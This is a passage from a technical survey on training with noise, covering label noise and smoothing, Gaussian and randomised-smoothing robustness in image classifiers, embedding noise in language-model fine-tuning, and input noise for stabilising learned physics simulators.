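where ∇f is the slope in the input, W the first-layer matrix and z a training input. A small trace thus limits the input slopes at the training points, including the normal ones. The gap is the factor ‖W‖², which contains the frozen weights. In the example with one hidden unit, increasing v leaves the trace unchanged and makes both the normal slope and the bound as large as one likes.

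Ma and Ying found a strong correlation between the two kinds of slope in a fully connected network trained on FashionMNIST and a convolutional one trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the learning rate and batch size across networks, but not the label noise. Convolution may also make the link stronger than for flat data, because each first-layer filter takes in only a small patch, and patches probably vary in nearly all of the filter's input directions. The frozen weights also disappear on curved data, so label noise could lower the normal slope there, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

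### Label noise that stays fixed

If the label noise is drawn once and kept, the errors no longer cancel. A flexible model can fit every wrong label, and then r goes to zero and the drift stops. Whether the drift continues therefore depends on whether the model can fit the noise. Blanc and colleagues point out that fresh noise of ±δ is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset with two permanent copies of each example, one labelled t + δ and the other t − δ. No function can fit both copies. But adding separate input noise to each copy makes their inputs differ, so a large enough network can fit both labels.

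A linear model shows what this does to stability. With clean inputs, w_y remains frozen. With fixed normal noise on the inputs, the model can use y to explain part of the label errors. These errors have variance τ² and are independent of the residuals with standard deviation s that the linear fit already leaves, so in the earlier law for fixed noise s becomes √(s² + τ²):

typical size of w_y = √(s² + τ²) / (σ√N).

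With τ = 1, σ = 0.1 and 100 examples, even a linear target now leads to a typical slope of 1. The bound of He and colleagues is zero for such a target because their labels are exact. Fresh label noise only makes w_y fluctuate more around the minimum, without shifting the minimum in this way.

A classifier that fits wrong labels makes errors close to correctly labelled inputs. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) shows that if a classifier fits all its training labels and some are wrong, it eventually misclassifies points in every region of the data as the dataset grows, even if its overall accuracy approaches the best possible. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) identifies memorised wrong labels as a source of adversarial examples and finds annotation mistakes in MNIST and CIFAR-10.

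Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, put a number on the danger. Let K be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover the data, and let a fraction p of the labels be flipped at random. If a classifier fits at least

(8K/p) ln(2K/δ)

examples perfectly, then with probability 1 − δ an adversary who can move inputs by ρ succeeds on at least a quarter of them. The argument is that most inputs then have a mislabelled training example nearby. For K = 1,000, p = 5% and δ = 1%, this takes about two million examples. If MNIST images filled their whole pixel space, it would take an impossible 10^784 for changes of 0.2 per pixel, yet networks trained on 50,000 noisy examples are already vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal prove that the bound can't be much better without further assumptions, so the extra vulnerability must come from the data or from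 how networks fit it. In their experiments, real annotation mistakes did less harm than the same rate of random flips.

Mislabelled training examples cause harm along the data manifold. Each one is a clean input, and if the manifold is flat, the step from one clean input to another is tangent to it. Making the classifier flat in the normal directions would therefore not remove the harm.

### Flipped labels and label smoothing

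You can't add a small random number to a class label, so adding label noise in classification means replacing some labels with other classes. These flips do not average to zero. Suppose that each time we use an example, we replace its label with probability p, choosing uniformly at random from the other K − 1 classes, where K is now the number of classes. The cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to several classes, is linear in the label, so its average over the flips is the loss for an average label that gives 1 − p to the true class and p/(K − 1) to each of the others.

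*Label smoothing* trains on such an average label, with no randomness. In the notation of *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), it gives the true class a weight of 1 − α + α/K and every other class α/K. Fresh flips have the same expected loss as smoothing with α = pK/(K − 1). For ten classes and p = 0.1, α is 0.11.

Experiments with flipped labels therefore mix the effect of noise in the gradients with that of a changed average label. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels flipped afresh at each step. Test accuracy was about 1.5% higher than with plain SGD. They attribute such gains to gradient noise, but their theory covers squared loss with zero-mean noise, and the changed average label could account for some of the gain. A comparison with label smoothing at the matching α would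 separate the two effects. The same question arises for *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025), which proves that fresh flips keep a small convolutional network from memorising the noise in its inputs when the useful signal is weak. In its tests on CIFAR-10, the advantage over ordinary training grew as the signal became weaker.

Smoothing does add an explicit penalty. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) writes the smoothed loss, up to a constant and an overall factor, as

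cross-entropy + α/(1 − α) × KL(u‖p),

where KL(u‖p) measures how far the predicted probabilities p are from the uniform distribution u. The penalty acts on confidence. With two classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the true class a probability of 95%, which is a score of 2.94. Without smoothing, a higher score always lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing.

The main argument for smoothing is that it improves calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) argues that smoothing does this by discouraging large differences between the scores of different classes. This helps an overconfident model, but if a model is right 99.9% of the time, lowering its confidence to 95% makes calibration worse. An alternative called label relaxation avoids this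 by setting the loss to zero whenever the wrong classes receive a total probability of at most α, so a confidence of 99.9% is not penalized.

Label smoothing can reduce stability off the manifold. In a linear classifier trained on clean data, training does not change w_y, but smoothing limits the scores. The shortest normal perturbation that changes the predicted class has length |score|/‖w_y‖. If ‖w_y‖ = 1, this length is 2.94 with α = 0.1. Without smoothing, training until the loss is 0.001 raises the score to 6.9, so the perturbation has to be more than twice as long.

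## Measured effects in image classifiers and language models

Adding Gaussian noise to training images has worked well on small problems. In the 2011 experiments of Rifai and colleagues, for example, it lowered the error on clean handwritten digits. It had a worse reputation on photographs. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described the noise level σ as controlling a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and their classifiers became steadily less accurate on ImageNet as σ grew. Later work found that noise used sparingly in training can lower the error on both clean and damaged photographs, but that the trade-off returns with more noise.

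### One noisy epoch in six

Wiemann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They train networks on clean images for five epochs (passes through the training data), then on noisy versions for one, and repeat the cycle, so 16 of the 100 epochs use noisy images.

Late in training, when the gradients on clean images have become small, a noisy epoch can suddenly produce much larger ones. Wiemann and colleagues therefore rescale each noisy gradient:

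rescaled gradient = f × (clean length / noisy length) × noisy gradient,

where the clean length is the average length of the gradient over the last clean epoch. They set f to 0.4, so a noisy gradient always ends up 40% as long as a recent clean one.

They trained a convolutional network, WideResNet, from scratch on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For ImageNet they fine-tuned two networks that others had already trained, the convolutional ResNet-50 and an attention-based vision transformer. Corruption error is the error on test images with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, fog and JPEG compression. Rendition error is the error on artworks and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. The table gives percentages, averaged over five runs.

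| Network | Noise | Clean error | Corruption error | Rendition error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | none | 25.7 | 52.6 | – |
| WideResNet | Gaussian | 24.9 | 47.5 | – |
| WideResNet | impulse | 24.8 | 49.3 | – |
| ResNet-50 | none | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 25.5 | 88.2 | 62.4 |
| ResNet-50 | impulse | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 |
| Vision transformer | none | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
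| Vision transformer | Gaussian | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| Vision transformer | impulse | 20.0 | 67.7 | 54.7 |

Noise lowered the error in all six comparisons in the table. Gaussian noise cut corruption error on CIFAR-100 by 5.1 points, about nine combined standard errors. The gains on clean images are less certain. The 0.8 points on CIFAR-100 and the 0.6 points for the vision transformer are both a little under two combined standard errors, though the agreement across all six comparisons gives them some support.

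The absolute corruption errors on ImageNet look odd. Even the mildest level of corruption raised ResNet-50's error from 25.8% to 82.6%, far more than such slight changes normally do. The differences between methods are probably more reliable than the absolute errors.

Noise also helps less than some alternatives. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of several image transformations, cut the corruption error on CIFAR-100 to 36.9% by itself, and adding Gaussian noise lowered it further to 35.3%. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss. It reduced the vision transformer's clean error from 20.1% to 17.5%, and adding noise reduced it by only another 0.1 percentage points.

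### Transfer to other kinds of damage

Three of the 15 kinds of damage are random noise, so a network trained on noise was trained on damage similar to part of the test. Wiemann and colleagues also report a score that excludes these three. On CIFAR-100, training with Gaussian noise lowered this score from 47.1% to 43.2% (lower is better), so it also helped with other kinds of damage.

If both scores are plain averages, the error on the three noise types alone fell from about 75% to 65%. The other twelve types improved less, but they account for about three fifths of the total gain because there are more of them.

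This is transfer between disturbances, not a direct measurement of stability off the data manifold. Blur and fog change many pixels in a coordinated way, and nobody knows how much of that change is perpendicular to the manifold of photographs.

### The trade-off returns

Wiemann and colleagues then varied f, the relative length of the noisy gradients, and also removed the rescaling altogether. These are the results for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-100:

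| Training | Clean error | Corruption error | Corruption error without noise types |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| f = 0.4 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| f = 1.0 | 25.6 | 45.1 | 42.0 |
| f = 2.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| No rescaling | 27.6 | 43.1 | 41.8 |

Without rescaling, the network is the most robust in the table and the least accurate on clean images. Up to about f = 1.0, noise improves robustness without reducing accuracy on clean images. Beyond that, clean error rises by 2 points, while error on the twelve other kinds of damage hardly changes. The extra robustness is to noise itself. By the same calculation as before, error on the three noise types falls from about 58% at f = 1.0 to 48% without rescaling.

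The frequency of noisy epochs has a similar effect. When more than one in six epochs were noisy, corruption error improved but clean accuracy could fall. Both effects faded when noisy epochs became very rare.

Because f = 0.4 was chosen using results like these, the gain on clean images may be slightly overstated. But the clean error was also below the baseline at f = 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so the gain doesn't depend on that one setting.

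### Better minima or ordinary regularisation

Wiemann and colleagues think the noise works mainly by changing the path of training. It randomises the gradient, so the parameters can leave a sharp, poor minimum and settle in a broader one.

A simpler explanation is that the noise penalizes steep slopes, which can lower the clean error when the noise is mild but raises it when the noise is strong. This predicts the pattern in the table, where the clean error is lowest at a low noise level and rises steadily after that. The other explanation also fits the pattern if too much noise pushes the network out of good minima as well as bad ones.

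The training loss on clean images could help distinguish the two explanations. If noise helps the network escape from minima with a high loss, the final training loss should be lower than without noise, whereas a penalty should leave it the same or raise it. Wiemann and colleagues report test errors, which should fall under either explanation. Another useful control would keep the schedule and the shortened steps but use clean images in every epoch, because shortening the steps in every sixth epoch also changes the effective learning rate.

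For now, ordinary regularisation seems sufficient to explain the benefit of adding noise. It explains why the benefit shrinks when training already includes SAM or AugMix, without assuming anything about which minima the network visits. However, the comparison with SAM is not decisive, because SAM also favours broad minima.

### Randomised smoothing

In the experiments so far, the trained network receives the test image unchanged. *Randomised smoothing* also adds noise when the classifier is in use. It classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the class with the most votes. This takes more computation, but it guarantees that no sufficiently small perturbation can change the answer.

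Cohen and colleagues proved the exact size of this guarantee. Suppose the classifier returns "cat" for a fraction p of all noisy copies of an image x, with p above one half. An adversary now moves x by δ. Of all the classifiers with this p, the one that loses the most "cat" votes has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. Only the noise along δ matters to it, and its boundary must lie at a distance of

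R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

from x, where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of the bell curve lies. If δ is shorter than R, "cat" keeps its majority even in this worst case, and therefore in every other. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64.

The proof requires no assumptions about the classifier or the data. It covers perturbations in every direction, both normal and tangential to the manifold, so we don't need to know where the manifold is. We can only estimate p from samples, which limits R. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label and we accept a 0.1% risk of error, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, so the largest radius we can certify is 3.8σ. Certifying larger perturbations therefore requires more noise.

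A classifier trained only on clean photographs does badly on the noisy copies, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise during training too. The next table shows their ImageNet results, as listed in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). The first column of results gives the accuracy on images that no adversary has altered. The others give the percentage of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size.

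| σ | No adversary | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 19 | 12 |

(The summary table of Cohen and colleagues assigns the 19% at radius 2 to σ = 0.5. That must be a slip, because the largest radius for σ = 0.5 is 1.9.)

These results show the trade-off clearly, but training with noise accounts for only part of the fall in accuracy from 67% to 44%. The classifier also has to work from noisy copies of images when in use. At σ = 0.5, the noise added to a photograph with 150,528 pixel values has a length of about 194 and destroys some of the detail. Networks that train on noise but then receive clean images, like those of Wiemann and colleagues, avoid this second source of error.

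The accuracy lost to noise also depends on resolution. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images tolerate more noise per pixel. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels divides the noise by four, so a 224 × 224 image at σ = 1 retains at least as much information as its 56 × 56 version at σ = 0.25. Most of the noise in the larger image lies in directions that don't help distinguish classes.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* improved the guarantee by training on perturbations chosen to fool the smoothed classifier. At σ = 0.25, this raised the percentage of images certified at radius 0.5 from 49% to as much as 56%, while accuracy without an adversary stayed at about 65%.

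### Removing the noise before classifying

A newer approach puts a denoiser in front of the classifier, so the classifier needs no training on noise. The system adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a generative model trained to take noise out of images), and classifies the result. The denoiser moves the input back towards the data manifold, and the classifier labels the resulting point. This is close to computing the constant normal extension directly.

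The denoiser is imperfect, however. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write its output as

denoised image = clean image + σ(ε − ε̂),

where ε is the noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the denoised and the clean image grew with σ. At high noise levels, the classifier again receives images unlike those it trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues solve this by training it on denoised images after all, and they search for the noise whose removal causes the largest classification loss. This improved certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

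Denoising lets smoothing start from a much better classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses one with 88.6% accuracy on ImageNet. Even so, a form of the trade-off remained for two methods that denoise in several steps, where taking five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy.

*Robust and Accurate* (2022) avoids part of the accuracy loss by smoothing only some images. It uses a selection rule to choose between an ordinary network and a smoothed one. When the ordinary network handled every image, accuracy on clean ImageNet images was 83.4%, with no guarantees. When the smoothed network handled them all, accuracy was between 55.6% and 59.8%, depending on the training method. Smoothing explains only part of the difference, because the ordinary network also had a stronger architecture.

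### Noise shaped like the data

*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* replaces the isotropic noise with noise that depends on the image's 500 nearest neighbours in the training set. Along each principal direction of these neighbours, the noise has variance σ²λ, where λ is the neighbours' variance in that direction.

The method obtains a guarantee by dividing the coordinate along each of these directions by √λ. The noise is isotropic in the new coordinates, so the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies and gives a ball of some radius r. In the original coordinates, this ball is an ellipsoid that extends r√λ along each direction. The certificate therefore allows larger changes along directions in which similar images differ more.

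One test used a network that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling. It was trained without noise and classified 92% of images correctly without smoothing. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent on 100 test images. Isotropic noise is much longer than the shaped noise at the same σ (388 against 60 at σ = 1), so the paper also includes isotropic noise of the same length as the shaped noise, and noise of that length spread evenly over the neighbours' directions.

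| σ | Isotropic | Isotropic, same length | Even, neighbours' directions only | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 80 | 89 | 91 |
| 1.0 | 45 | 47 | 82 | 86 |

At σ = 1, the shaped noise does 39 points better than isotropic noise of the same length. Keeping the noise in the neighbours' directions accounts for 35 of those points, and the exact shape adds only four, or four images. Isotropic noise is also at a disadvantage here because the network never trained on it, as it would have in ordinary smoothing. The 45% in the first column means little, since at high noise the network predicts "not smiling" for almost any image.

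The certificate does not cover stability off the manifold. Five hundred neighbours span at most 499 directions around their average, while each image has 150,528 pixel values. The ellipsoid has no thickness in the remaining directions, so even slight sensor noise moves an image outside it.

The guarantee has two further limits in use. First, it assumes that the noise keeps the shape computed for the original image. A system that receives a changed image and looks up new neighbours would use a different shape, and the theorem doesn't cover its answer. Second, the shaped noise visibly alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, so for a network that detects smiles, an unchanged answer isn't always right. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem with the handwritten 3 that became a 5.

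### Noise on token embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its *embedding*. LLaMA-2, a family of models from 2023, has 32,000 tokens, and in its smallest version each embedding has 4,096 numbers. At each position, ordinary text can therefore produce only 32,000 isolated points in a 4,096-dimensional space, and any small step away from one of them leads off the data. Together the points can span all the directions, so they don't freeze the weights as flat data would, but the training text still doesn't determine what the model does between these points.

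Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise in these gaps during fine-tuning, the stage at which a pretrained model learns to follow instructions from example answers. For a text of L tokens with d numbers each, the noise is

α/√(Ld) × random numbers between −1 and 1,

drawn afresh at each step. The target answer stays the same. Because the square of such a random number averages 1/3, the noise over the whole text has a length of about α/√3, however long the text is. Each token's share shrinks as the text grows. With α = 5, it is about 0.36 for 64 tokens and 0.13 for 512.

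Labels would conflict if noise moved one token's embedding to another's position. Jain and colleagues checked for this by finding the nearest token to each noisy embedding. In 5,200 training examples, no token changed at the noise levels they used (α up to 15). In a separate test over the whole vocabulary, at most 0.4% of tokens changed, even at high noise. In the terms used for curved data, the noise almost always stays within the reach.

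Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers from an older model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the fine-tuned model's answers to 805 test instructions with the older model's. The fine-tuned model won 29.8% of these comparisons after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.7% after fine-tuning with noise. On three other datasets, noise raised the win rate by 8 to 9 points. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so noise did not visibly reduce accuracy.

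Much of the gain seems to come with longer answers. On Alpaca, noise raised the average answer length from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Jain and colleagues tested this on the earlier LLaMA-1, where noise raised the win rate from 32.4% to 62.0%. Asking the model trained without noise for a long and comprehensive answer raised its win rate to 48.0%, more than half of the gain. Forcing it to continue for at least 250 tokens raised the rate to only 38.6%, so length alone does not produce the full gain.

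The measured gain also depends on the judge. With ChatGPT instead of GPT-4 as the judge, the same LLaMA-2 models scored 48.3% and 62.6%, a gain of 14 points instead of 35. In a small human test, the paper's own authors served as judges and preferred the noise-trained model's answer in 88 of 140 cases, with 22 draws.

The training curves suggest ordinary regularisation. When both models were evaluated without noise, the one trained with noise had a clearly higher loss on the training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset. It also copied the wording of the training answers less. Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation of why the method works. They measured answer quality but not how much the output changes when an embedding moves, so the experiments don't show whether the noise made the model more stable.

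### Smaller gains in later tests

Later studies found much smaller effects. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models on 1,000 long, carefully revised answers, with and without embedding noise. The win rate here is against GPT-4-Turbo, a much stronger opponent. MT-Bench is a separate test in which GPT-4 scores answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Win rate, no noise | Win rate, noise | MT-Bench, no noise | MT-Bench, noise |
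|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.00% | 7.88% | 4.18 | 4.28 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.74% | 11.94% | 6.00 | 6.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | 8.44% | 8.76% | 6.09 | 5.98 |

Only the smallest model's win rate rose noticeably. With about 800 test instructions, a win rate near 7% has a standard error of roughly 0.9 points, so even that gain is uncertain. The models already gave long answers without the noise, and adding it barely changed their average length. This fits the suspicion that much of the original gain came from lengthening the short answers that models learn to give from Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning data matters more than the noise.

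The benefit may also depend on the amount of training data. The *TeleChat Technical Report* (2024), on a family of language models, states that the benefit shrinks as training data increases and becomes negligible when data is plentiful. A regulariser should become less useful in this way, since a larger dataset leaves less overfitting to prevent. In the report's human evaluation, judges preferred the noise-trained model 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

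Some follow-ups are hard to compare with the original. *SymNoise* (2023) reports 69.0% on the Alpaca test with a symmetric form of noise, about four points above the original method, but this kind of test rewards longer answers. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (2024), which tries the method on medical language models, prints the noise scale as √(α/(Ld)) instead of α/√(Ld). If its code also uses that formula, its best setting of α = 5 adds less than half as much noise as α = 5 does in the original.

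Where the noise enters the network also matters. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) adds small perturbations chosen to raise the loss. They worked best on the embeddings, but accuracy fell sharply when the same method perturbed the activations of intermediate layers. The paper argues that noise on the embeddings resembles realistic edits, such as a swapped word or a missing letter, while noise deeper in the network creates states that no sentence could produce. The comparison to realistic edits is doubtful, because the paper's best perturbations changed each number by at most 0.0001, and even the much larger random noise of Jain and colleagues almost never turned one token into another.

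Real typing errors are a different kind of disturbance. A missing letter replaces one or more tokens with others, so the input jumps between points already in the vocabulary instead of drifting into the gap around one of them. To prepare a model for this, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) adds character errors to some of the training prompts during instruction tuning and keeps the answers to the clean prompts as targets. The timing was critical, since fine-tuning the last four layers of a finished model on pairs of clean and misspelt text appeared to improve its response to noise but reduced its accuracy on actual tasks to nearly zero.

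## Models that take their own predictions as input

The disturbances in the last section came from outside the model, such as sensor noise, fog or a misspelt word. Many models also create their own disturbances, because they take their own predictions as input, including any errors. A learned fluid simulator predicts the fluid's state a fraction of a second ahead, uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this for thousands of steps. Weather models do the same, as do video models that generate a few frames at a time. A robot's controller does it indirectly, since each action changes the situation it has to respond to next. Such a chain of predictions is called a *rollout*.

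These models are usually trained on single steps, from a true state to the true next state. In a rollout, only the first input is a true state. The later inputs include the model's own predictions, so each error carries into the next input and errors compound. *Clean Forcing* (2026) describes this mismatch between training and rollout in video models, which train on clean earlier frames but then continue from their own imperfect ones.

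### How errors compound

Suppose each step multiplies the existing error by m and adds a new error d:

next error = m × current error + d.

If each step multiplies the existing error by m and adds a one-step error d, an error that starts at zero reaches d(mⁿ − 1)/(m − 1) after n steps, or nd if m is 1. After 50 steps, the error is about 1,164d for m = 1.1 and 50d for m = 1, while for m = 0.5 it never exceeds 2d. Halving d only halves these figures.

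One-step accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy over long runs. *Physics-Informed Coarsening for Multigrid Graph Neural Surrogates* (2026) compares several ways of choosing mesh points for a simulator of deforming solids. One had an error of 0.00010 after one step and 0.0150 over a rollout. Another had a larger one-step error, 0.00017, but a smaller rollout error, 0.0081.

Some of the error growth comes from the system being modeled. In a chaotic system such as the atmosphere, every small error grows, and the time it takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) is the *Lyapunov time*. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) points out that a model of a chaotic system must amplify errors at least this fast, so training can't remove this part of the growth.

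Models often amplify errors more than the system they imitate does. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *When Does Jacobian Fine-Tuning Stabilize Neural PDE Emulators?*, trained networks to imitate the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem. One network had a one-step error of 0.4%, yet its error passed 50% within four steps. The Lyapunov time is 57 steps, so the true equation amplifies errors by about 1.8% per step. With only that amplification, the total error after four steps would have been about 1.6%.

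### Two multipliers

A linear example with one tangential coordinate x and one normal coordinate y shows what input noise can do about this. All clean data has y = 0, x has variance 1, and the true system leaves x unchanged. The model is

next x = m_x · x

next y = m_y · y.

Training on clean data brings m_x to its true value, 1, but leaves m_y at its initial value, say 1.1. The model then makes no error in a one-step test on clean data. In a rollout, however, an error of 0.001 in y grows to 0.117 in 50 steps.

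Now add fresh noise of standard deviation σ to both coordinates and keep the clean next state as the target. The expected loss is

(m_x − 1)² + σ²m_x² + σ²m_y².

The minimum is at m_y = 0, so the model removes any error in y in a single step. But the noise also shrinks the tangential slope to m_x = 1/(1 + σ²). For σ = 0.1, m_x is 0.990. This 1% loss is easy to overlook in a one-step test, but after 50 steps only 61% of the signal is left.

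Less noise preserves more of the signal but slows training. The share of the signal that survives n prediction steps is about e^(−nσ²), so σ must be at most 0.014 to keep 99% over 50 steps. Errors in y stop growing once m_y falls below 1. At a learning rate of 0.01, this takes about 480 training steps for σ = 0.1 and 24,000 for σ = 0.014.

### Target correction

*Target correction* prevents the tangential multiplier from shrinking by changing the label to suit the noisy input. If noise moves the input from (x, 0) to (x + ε_x, ε_y), the correct next value of the first coordinate is x + ε_x. With that label there is no conflict, and m_x stays at 1. The data contains no such answer for y, so someone has to know how the true system behaves off the manifold or choose how the model should behave there. In the example, the possible labels lead to these multipliers:

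| Label for the noisy input | m_x | m_y |
|---|---|---|
| (x, 0), the clean next state | 0.990 | 0 |
| (x + ε_x, ε_y), the noise carried over | 1 | 1 |
| (x + ε_x, 0), the next state of the nearest clean point | 1 | 0 |
| (x + ε_x, bε_y), the true response of the system | 1 | b |

The nearest-point label applies the constant normal extension to the system's motion. It gives the best multipliers for staying on the data without losing the signal, but it requires knowing the normal directions. Using the true response as the label requires a solver that can start from the noisy state, and the multiplier b may be greater than 1 if the real system is unstable there.

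Learned simulators use a more limited correction. Many of them predict the change in the state instead of the next state. *Learning Mesh-Based Simulation with Graph Networks* (Pfaff, Fortunato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the correction with a point that moves from 2 to 3. If noise shifts the starting position to 2.1, the original label of 1 would take the point to 3.1, so they reduce the label to 0.9 to bring it to 3. This stops errors from persisting, but the target is again the clean next state, so the tangential multiplier still shrinks.

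Sometimes this correction is only partly possible, as in a cloth simulator that predicts acceleration from position and velocity. Suppose a point was at 1.4, is now at 2 and will next be at 3, so its velocity rises from 0.6 to 1. Adding noise of 0.1 to the current position moves it to 2.1 and raises the apparent velocity to 0.7. An acceleration of 0.2 then gives the right next position, 3, but a velocity of 0.9 instead of 1, while an acceleration of 0.3 gives the right velocity but puts the point at 3.1. Pfaff and colleagues tuned the balance between the two corrections and got the best result with a weight of 10% on the position correction.

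A governing equation can replace the recorded labels. *Physics-informed MeshGraphNets (PI-MGNs)* (2024) trains a network to satisfy such an equation. The network receives the noisy state while the equation uses the clean one, so the network learns to produce the correct solution from a noisy input.

### Noise in graph-network simulators

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) made input noise a standard part of learned simulation. Its simulator represents water, sand or a sticky material called goop as thousands of particles, and a network computes how neighbouring particles affect each other. The network's input includes each particle's last five velocities. During training, noise accumulates over these velocities as a random walk, imitating how errors build up when the simulator takes its own predictions as input.

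On goop, adding more noise raised the one-step error, but the rollout error was lowest at an intermediate noise level. This is the trade-off the two multipliers predict. Random-walk noise also gave better rollouts than noise on the latest velocity alone or independent noise on each velocity. With the chosen settings, the typical position error was about 0.00005 of the container's width after one step and 0.043 over a 400-step rollout. *Differentiable graph neural network simulator for forward and inverse modeling* (2025) credits the noise with reducing rollout error about tenfold.

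Pfaff and colleagues extended the approach to meshes and searched for the best noise level around the size of the model's one-step error. For water flowing past a cylinder, the error was 0.0023 after one step, 0.0063 over 50 steps and 0.041 over 600. A model trained on 400-step trajectories ran for 40,000 steps. But all their models and baselines trained with noise, so these figures don't show how much the noise contributed. The random-walk recipe is still in use, for example in *Differentiable Graph Neural Network Simulator for the Back-Analysis of Post-Liquefaction Residual Strength* (2026), which simulates flowing soil.

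### Noise in reservoir forecasting

*Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (Wikner, Harvey and colleagues, 2022) makes a more direct comparison. It forecasts solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation with a reservoir computer, a network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that training sets only the output weights. The network's internal state retains information about earlier inputs.

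They tested each training method on 1,000 rollouts of 192 Lyapunov times. The valid time, measured in separate tests, is the number of Lyapunov times before the forecast error exceeds 20%. The last column measures one-step error on the states that the model itself produces. It compares each step of a rollout with the step the true equation would take from the same state, and gives the difference as a fraction of the average distance between successive true states.

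| Training | Stable rollouts | Valid time | One-step error in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0 | 0.05 | unbounded |
| Slope penalty | 0 | 0.25 | unbounded |
| Ridge penalty | 565 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Slope and ridge penalties | 1,000 | 2.88 | 0.0092 |
| Noise and ridge penalty | 1,000 | 4.24 | 0.0028 |
| Multi-step slope and ridge penalties | 1,000 | 4.27 | 0.0028 |

Without noise, the ridge penalty had to be about 300 million times as strong as it was with noise, and still stabilised only 57% of the rollouts. A penalty that strong also shrinks the weights the forecast depends on, whereas noise mainly suppresses those that amplify small input errors.

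The multi-step penalty, which Wikner and colleagues call Linearized Multi-Noise Training, is a formula for the average effect of small noise. Because the reservoir has memory, noise at one step also affects later outputs. Penalising only the response to the latest input gave a valid time of 2.88. Including four steps of noise raised it to 4.27, and a fifth step did not increase it further.

The best settings were close to those at which some rollouts became unstable. More noise would have given a larger safety margin, but forecasts would have stayed accurate for less time. Wikner and colleagues chose each method's settings using results on the test series, which probably makes all the methods look slightly better than they are, but this can't explain a gap as large as that between 565 and 1,000 stable rollouts.

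### When stabilising a model pays off

Bangera and Gupta provide a way to predict whether a model would benefit from such methods. They take the one-step mistakes that a model actually makes and calculate how large the rollout error would be if the true system carried those mistakes forward. The *amplification ratio* is

ρ = actual rollout error / rollout error under the true dynamics.

If ρ is close to 1, the model amplifies errors no more than the physics does, and a stabilising method has nothing to remove. If ρ is large, most of the error comes from the model's own excess amplification. When a method removes this excess but multiplies the one-step error by c, the rollout error changes by a factor of about

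c/ρ.

For example, a method that makes one-step error 1.5 times as large reduces the rollout error by 62% if ρ is 4, but increases it by 25% if ρ is 1.2.

Bangera and Gupta tested this on four chaotic equations with small networks of up to 33,000 parameters, measuring errors after one Lyapunov time. They fine-tuned each network to respond to small input changes as the numerical solver does (the true-response label in the earlier table). The fine-tuning reduced the rollout error by more than 10% in only one of 34 training runs with ρ of 1.25 or less, but in all 20 runs with ρ of at least 4. In those 20, the error fell by an average factor of 8 for the smallest networks and 55 for the larger ones.

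Input noise with clean targets did about as well as the best version of this method and needs no solver, though the comparison mostly covers the smallest networks. The success of input noise is less surprising given that the noise was the same size as the network's own one-step error. Such noise, at 0.4% of the signal, would shrink a tangential multiplier by a total of only about 0.1% over 57 steps.

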